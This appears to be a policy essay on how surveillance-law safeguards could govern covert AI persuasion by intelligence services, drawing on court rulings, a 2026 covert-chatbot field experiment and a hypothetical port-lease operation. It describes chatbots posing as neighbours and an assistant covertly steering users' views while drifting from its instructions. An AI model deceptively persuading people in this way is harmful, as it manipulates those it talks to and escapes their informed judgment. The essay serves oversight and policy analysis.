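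The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has eleven federal judges and works mostly in secret. It decides whether the government may tap a suspected spy's phone in the United States. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress renewed in 2024, the court also reviews the general rules for collecting foreigners' messages from American communications companies. Normally once a year, it examines how agencies choose targets, search the results and protect Americans' information, but it does not approve each target.

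The court does not rule on what an agency says. If an intelligence officer used intercepted messages to find foreign officials with gambling debts and a chatbot then played on their fears, the court's rules could limit how the officer searched and shared the messages, but not what the chatbot said. The court also does not supervise most interception conducted entirely abroad, which agencies carry out under a 1981 presidential order. An agency that only posts messages would have no reason to go to the court.

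The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with five seats, can demand documents from agencies and question their staff, but Congress limited its work to reviewing measures against terrorism. Even on those measures, it can only advise. The board could examine a chatbot that tried to draw Americans away from a violent extremist group. The anti-vaccine campaign was part of a contest with China, so it would probably have been outside the board's remit.

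President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, leaving one member and no quorum. The board therefore cannot open formal new reviews or issue reports in its own name, though its staff can continue earlier work. That month he also dismissed the Defence Department's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. The department's inspector general can audit influence operations and read the secret files, and is the internal official best placed to find out what an AI system told people. The dismissals give any successor a reason to be cautious about using these powers.

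American courts offer little recourse to people outside the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign citizens abroad have no rights under the American Constitution, whereas Germany's constitutional court ruled that year that German basic rights do protect foreigners abroad. A Filipino who refused a vaccine because of posts from an account posing as a neighbour has practically no prospect of a hearing in an American court. Americans have constitutional rights but would struggle to prove that they were targets. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that interception of their calls was "certainly impending". The European Court of Human Rights lets people complain on much weaker evidence when they have no effective remedy at home.

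## Applying surveillance safeguards to AI persuasion

The European Court of Human Rights requires national law to define eight matters for bulk interception, and these are the most detailed starting point for rules on AI persuasion. Some would suit an AI influence operation with small changes. Those on content, deletion and complaints would not, mainly because a chatbot generates its own messages, nobody can delete a changed belief, and targets rarely suspect anything.

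| What the law must define for interception | Nearest equivalent for AI persuasion | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grounds for approval | Permitted goals | Well |
| 2. When the authorities may intercept someone's communications | Permitted audiences | Partly |
| 3. How approval works | Approval by an independent body before the first message | Well |
| 4. How analysts select, examine and use material | The goal, audience, claims and model that the approval covers | Badly |
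| 5. Precautions for passing material on | Rules on giving allies profiles, scripts and trained models | Partly |
| 6. Limits on duration and storage, and when to erase | An end date, and some way to undo the effects | Badly |
| 7. Independent supervision | Inspection of instructions and messages | Well |
| 8. Independent review afterwards | Complaints from people who suspect manipulation | Badly |

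### Goals, audiences and approval

A law can list the permitted goals of persuasion as easily as the grounds for interception, but the list would have to be shorter. Under Britain's interception system, threats to national security included activities meant to undermine parliamentary democracy by "political, industrial or violent means". Such a broad definition does limited damage when a service only reads messages, because the messages may show that a strike or a campaign is harmless. But a service that used the same definition to choose whom to persuade could treat a radical party's popularity as the threat.

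The European Court of Human Rights allows broad grounds for interception when other safeguards make up for them. Several of those safeguards work poorly for persuasion, so the grounds for using it would have to be narrow. The law might let a service use persuasion to stop an attack, draw people out of violent groups or answer a hostile state's false claims, but prohibit anything aimed at an election, a referendum or a lawful protest at home.

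Operations abroad need limits too. *Subversive Disinformation*, a legal study from Leiden University, describes a rule of international law against propaganda that incites another country's people to revolt or strife. The rule dates back to the French Revolution. A national law could prohibit operations with these aims, which would give the country's own inspectors a ban they could enforce.

Surveillance rules that protect residents transfer only in part to AI persuasion. Britain's warrants for external communications also let GCHQ collect some domestic messages, but it had to choose the cables most likely to carry useful foreign traffic and keep domestic collection to a minimum. Analysts also needed a minister's personal approval to search for the messages of someone known to be in Britain. A service that wanted to persuade foreigners could similarly choose platforms and languages that few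 residents use. But the approval for searches has no equivalent, because it protected residents after collection, when GCHQ could still leave their emails unread, and it is too late to protect residents from a chatbot's message once they have read it.

The approval process for surveillance transfers well to AI persuasion. The judges and boards that approve interception already have security clearances and judge whether a measure is necessary and proportionate. The Court requires approvers to be independent of the government, but they need not be judges. Britain's interception applications also had to explain, as far as practicable, which other methods the agency had considered and why they would not work. For persuasion, the obvious alternative is to say the same thing openly. If the agency replied that nobody would believe the message from a government, it would be admitting that people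 would judge it differently if they knew who sent it.

### What an approval would cover

When an agency searches for a selector such as an email address, it gets the messages that contain that address, so an overseer who knows the categories of selectors has a fair idea of what analysts will read. An approval for a chatbot could specify the goal, the audience, the claims it may make and the version of the model, but these terms would not determine what the chatbot says.

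*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence of how far a chatbot can drift from its instructions. For this field experiment, the researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, and 3,160 American voters used it. For eight weeks, some had a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to bring up the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening.

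The assistant followed the same instructions whichever side it took, but it argued the two sides differently. It often argued for the payment directly, without mentioning drawbacks, but often conceded the benefits before arguing against it. It also brought up the subject less often when arguing against the payment, in 1.8 conversations per person compared with 3.0. The researchers had not asked for this difference. They needed a second model to delete closing paragraphs in which the subject seemed forced.

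An approval board would face the same problem with higher stakes. It could limit a chatbot to a list of checked facts and have another program block everything else. That would reduce false claims, but the chatbot could still exploit someone's loneliness without saying anything false. Officers could approve every message before the chatbot sent it, but the service would then lose the speed that gave AI its advantage over human debaters.

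It might be better for the service to run several hundred trial conversations with volunteers or simulated targets and show the board the transcripts. The service would need new approval whenever it changed the model or the model's instructions. The board would then judge what the system does as well as what the service asked it to do, though a determined target could still draw out replies that had not appeared in the trials.

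The Court's extra check on selectors that point to an identifiable person fits persuasion well. A service that wants a chatbot to befriend a particular young man could likewise record its reasons and have someone else verify them. The Court accepts an internal check for selectors, but a chatbot posing as a friend is more intrusive than a search, so an outside check would be more appropriate.

### Sharing and deletion

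The Court's rules on secure storage and onward disclosure would also work for sharing profiles of people a service wants to persuade. They work less well for a model trained on past conversations to persuade a particular population. An ally could use the model on its own voters, and the Court does not require the recipient's protections to match the sender's. Approval to share a persuasion model would therefore have to cover how the ally may use it.

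An ally might also run a campaign on the service's behalf, aimed at residents of the service's own country. A persuasion law could forbid this, as the Court does for interception.

The Court's rules on deletion assume that the harm of interception lies largely in the record it leaves. If an agency stops intercepting someone's calls and destroys the recordings, it undoes part of the intrusion. Persuasion leaves changed beliefs, which no order can erase. An end date would still help, because most of the AI's effect in the 2026 experiments had worn off within five to ten months. But some decisions, such as a vote or an enlistment, last longer than the belief behind them.

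Deleting the messages would do more harm than good, because they are the only evidence of what the chatbot told people. The service should probably have to keep them for as long as anyone might complain, in a sealed store that its own analysts cannot search. This protects targets from manipulation but reduces their privacy somewhat, since the store would also hold all their replies.

### Inspection and complaints

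Inspection could work better for chatbots than for interception. Inspectors at GCHQ mostly judged analysts' written reasons for their searches, but inspectors of a chatbot could read every word it sent. They could also run the same model with the same instructions to see how it behaves, for instance when someone mentions being suicidal.

Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by commercial chatbots, because the persuasion has to appear in the chatbots' answers. Researchers could send the same questions every week and notice when the answers became more political. They could not do this with an intelligence service's chatbot that talks only to selected targets, so inspectors would need internal access.

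Complaints are much harder to adapt. The Court lets states rely on them in place of notification, which works because people know that they use email and that agencies intercept it. Someone who believes they are chatting with a neighbour has no reason to suspect anything. In the basic income experiment, people given the covertly persuasive assistant rated it as trying harder to persuade them than people given the ordinary one did, but only by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale.

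Notifying people after an operation would achieve more for persuasion than for interception. Someone who learns that a friendly neighbour was a chatbot can reconsider what it told them, whereas learning of an old phone tap does not undo the intrusion. But intelligence services have strong reasons not to notify people, since one angry recipient could expose a network of accounts. An independent body could decide when enough time has passed to notify them. It could also appoint a permanent advocate with access to the files, like the representative who argues for privacy before Sweden's Foreign Intelligence Court. The advocate could bring challenges for people who do not know they have a case.

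### Harm to people who were never targets

The eight criteria protect individuals whose messages an agency might read, but covert persuasion also harms people who never talk to the chatbot. If 30 of the 100 members of a town's online group are fake, the real members get a false idea of what their neighbours think, even if none of them replies to a fake account. People also find it harder to trust honest strangers once they know that a government runs such accounts.

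Judging proportionality one person at a time misses the combined harm of persuasion. A message that shifts each reader's view slightly may look trivial, but a million such shifts could decide a close vote. An overseer would need to know how many people a service's operations reach in total and how many sides of the same debate they have taken. The Court had no reason to require this for interception, because reading one more person's emails does not change what everyone else believes.

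### A worked example

The following operation is hypothetical, and all its figures are assumptions. A European intelligence service learns that a neighbouring country may lease a port to a hostile navy. It sets up chatbots that pose as local people and argue against the lease, holding one conversation each with 40,000 people. If the conversations raise opposition to the lease by three percentage points, 1,200 more people oppose it. If 2% of the conversations reach residents of the service's own country, perhaps because they speak the same language, the chatbots have talked to 800 residents and changed the minds of about 24.

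Before approving the operation, an overseer could ask whether it is lawful to persuade another country's people in this way, and why the embassy could not make the same case openly. The overseer could also ask what evidence supports each claim, and what the chatbots would do if someone threatened violence against the government. The service should have to say how many residents it expects to reach and at what number it would stop. A limit of 400 would have ended this operation halfway through.

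Afterwards, inspectors could read 800 conversations with residents, but probably not 40,000. If they read 300 of the 40,000, chosen at random, and found no serious breach, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 1% contained one, but there could still be up to 400 breaches. They could therefore read more conversations from the riskiest group, such as people who mentioned debt or illness.

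It would be much harder to find out whether the operation had worked. The service would have to compare people who had talked to the chatbots with similar people who had not. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group: 16 times the variance (a measure of how much answers differ), divided by the square of the difference one hopes to detect. With a yes-or-no question, the variance is at most 0.25, when opinion is evenly split. For a three-point shift:

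16 × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

The service would therefore need to survey about 4,400 people in each group, or 8,800 in all, to have even an 80% chance of detecting a real shift at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. For a fair comparison, it would have to choose at random whom not to contact and then question both groups without revealing why, which would amount to an experiment on people who had not agreed to one.

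With 800 people in each group, the same rule detects only shifts of about seven points or more, so inspectors could not detect a three-point shift among residents. When effects are small, an overseer would do better to judge an operation by what the chatbots said and how many people they reached, both of which the logs would record.

### Why the real effect may be smaller

The three-point assumption could be too high. In the basic income experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion raised support for the assigned side by an estimated one point, which was too small to distinguish from zero on that measure. A single open conversation about the policy, with other participants, raised it by 21 points. In the port case, a one-point shift would mean 400 people, eight of them residents, and detecting it would take 40,000 people in each comparison group.

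Velez and colleagues found that basic income seldom came up, although they had chosen it because it relates to everyday topics such as jobs and money, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the assistant mention it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics to discuss, but 40% still never encountered the argument. It appeared in about 3.4% of conversations.

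Participants whose conversations offered more openings heard the argument more often but were no more persuaded, so the argument's rarity does not fully explain its weak effect. A passing remark is probably a weak way to persuade. Sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in covert conversations and 212 in open ones.

A fake neighbour in the port operation can bring up the port directly, while the assistant in the study had to wait for an opening. The researchers also kept their instructions restrained to avoid suspicion and did not train the model specially to persuade. But many people would ignore a stranger with opinions about a port. Three points might therefore be too low an estimate for people who hold a full conversation and too high an average across everyone the chatbots approach.

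### Banning covert influence at home

The simplest published proposal is to forbid covert influence on a country's own public. In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, the American law professor Deeks (2023) suggests that Congress ban high-risk uses of AI that are "intended to or have a high likelihood of influencing" American politics, policies, opinion or media. The law on covert action bans only operations intended to do so. The wider wording would also cover a campaign aimed abroad that was very likely to influence Americans by accident. However, the 24 people in the port example would hardly count as public opinion. A numerical limit on residents reached would be easier to enforce.

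The main objection to a flat ban is that it would also forbid the easiest operations to defend, such as using a chatbot under a false name to talk a 19-year-old out of a bomb plot. Lawmakers could largely meet this objection by banning campaigns aimed at the public or at politics, while allowing operations against a named person if they have independent approval. The American military's 2009 ban on domestic propaganda suggests that armed forces can operate under such a ban.

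### Approval by judges or elected leaders

In the British interception case, three of the Court's judges wanted bulk interception to require a judge's approval, and the same requirement could apply to covert persuasion. Deeks would instead require the president's approval. Before agencies used a high-risk AI tool, the president would have to sign a document naming the agency, confirming that the use is lawful and finding that the benefits outweigh the risks. Congressional committees would learn of the approval soon afterwards. The proposal covers tools whose exposure could seriously damage diplomatic relations, so it would arguably have covered the anti-vaccine campaign in the Philippines if AI had run it.

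*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026) proposes that governments notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber operation. It examines six such bodies, including those in Britain, Germany and the United States, and concludes that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude specific operations still under way. The same restrictions would probably apply to a notice about persuasion.

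Notification also works best when an operation has a clear beginning. Patel (2025) points out in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* that some AI systems run continuously, which makes it hard to say what an agency should report. An agency might use the same network of fake accounts to argue about a port in March and an airbase in April. The law could treat any new goal or audience as a new operation, though agencies would then have a reason to define their goals broadly.

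A deeper objection is that approving the practice makes it look acceptable, as critics said of the interception judgments. The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute, in Verfassungsblog's *Procedural Fetishism and Mass Surveillance under the ECHR* (2021), blames this on the Court's focus on safeguards. Similar safeguards for persuasion might likewise lead governments to defend a practice they now deny. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks gives a practical reason for preferring procedure, that people agree on it more easily than on substance. Zalnieriute is worried partly by that ease of agreement.

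The objection is stronger for persuasion than for interception. An independent reviewer found that nothing could replace bulk interception, but nobody has published comparable evidence for covert persuasion by AI. But Britain and the United States already run such operations, often without a judge's approval, so refusing to regulate them would not stop them. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by banning the practice in general, with a few exceptions that expire unless parliament renews them.

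### Opening message logs to inspectors

Inspectors could do little without complete logs, so a law on persuasion would have to require services to keep them. But the logs would create a new archive of private conversations, including things people confided to someone they thought was a friend. Sealing the logs would reduce that danger, but hackers might still break in or a later government might open them.

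A service could also keep the logs selectively or describe them misleadingly. MI5, for example, gave false evidence to a tribunal and the High Court. Malik and colleagues propose that overseers question the technical staff in closed session. A misleading report is easy to write, but several people would find it hard to keep up the same false story under repeated questioning. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for classified oversight.

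### Reporting to the public

Public reporting on AI persuasion has a precedent in surveillance. Patel notes that Congress required the US government to review important rulings of its secret surveillance court for release, and that the public has learned a good deal from the redacted versions. The Berlin think tank interface wants European agencies to report on the personal data they buy as fully as the law allows. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* proposes a UN-backed AI Influence Observatory. Such an outside body could publish findings that a government would prefer to keep secret, though it would probably see little of the most carefully hidden operations.

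A government that published its covert campaigns would also give material to rivals that publish nothing. If Britain announced that it had run chatbots in Russian, Moscow could dismiss genuine Russian critics as British bots. Rivals also face no comparable limits on the operations themselves. *Channeling Augustus*, by Yayboke, an American researcher and chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, argues that the United States underuses AI in offensive information operations and need not "play fair" with foreign targets who will not restrain their own operations. But the essay opposes using such tools at home and calls for human control at several points.

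The argument about rivals has some force for foreign operations, where waiting for approval may cause delays. It does not justify deceiving a country's own residents, since China's freedom to manipulate Taiwanese readers does not make it more useful for the Netherlands to manipulate Dutch voters. interface also argues that democracies can credibly condemn unrestrained surveillance only if they hold their own agencies to account, and the same applies to propaganda. A government could start by publishing figures that reveal little, such as the number of operations approved, refused and stopped. IPCO already publishes the number of bulk interception warrants in Britain.

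### Limits on suppliers

Security agencies may lack the money and skills to build AI systems alone, as Vogiatzoglou notes on Verfassungsblog, so lawmakers could also restrict what AI companies may supply to them. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* proposes standard tests of how well models persuade people. Lawmakers could require companies to run these tests before releasing a model, and an agency's overseers could use the results when deciding which models the agency may use.

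Patel doubts that technology companies will restrain security agencies, because they have promoted AI as essential to national security and warned against regulation. Anthropic did refuse some uses of its AI, but persuasion was not among them. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's labeling of the company as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

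*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes planned American procurement rules that would make AI suppliers grant the government irrevocable rights to any lawful use. Under such rules, a supplier could refuse to help with covert persuasion only where a law already forbade it. A law binding suppliers directly would be a firmer safeguard than a company's own terms, but it would do little to restrain agencies that run downloaded models.
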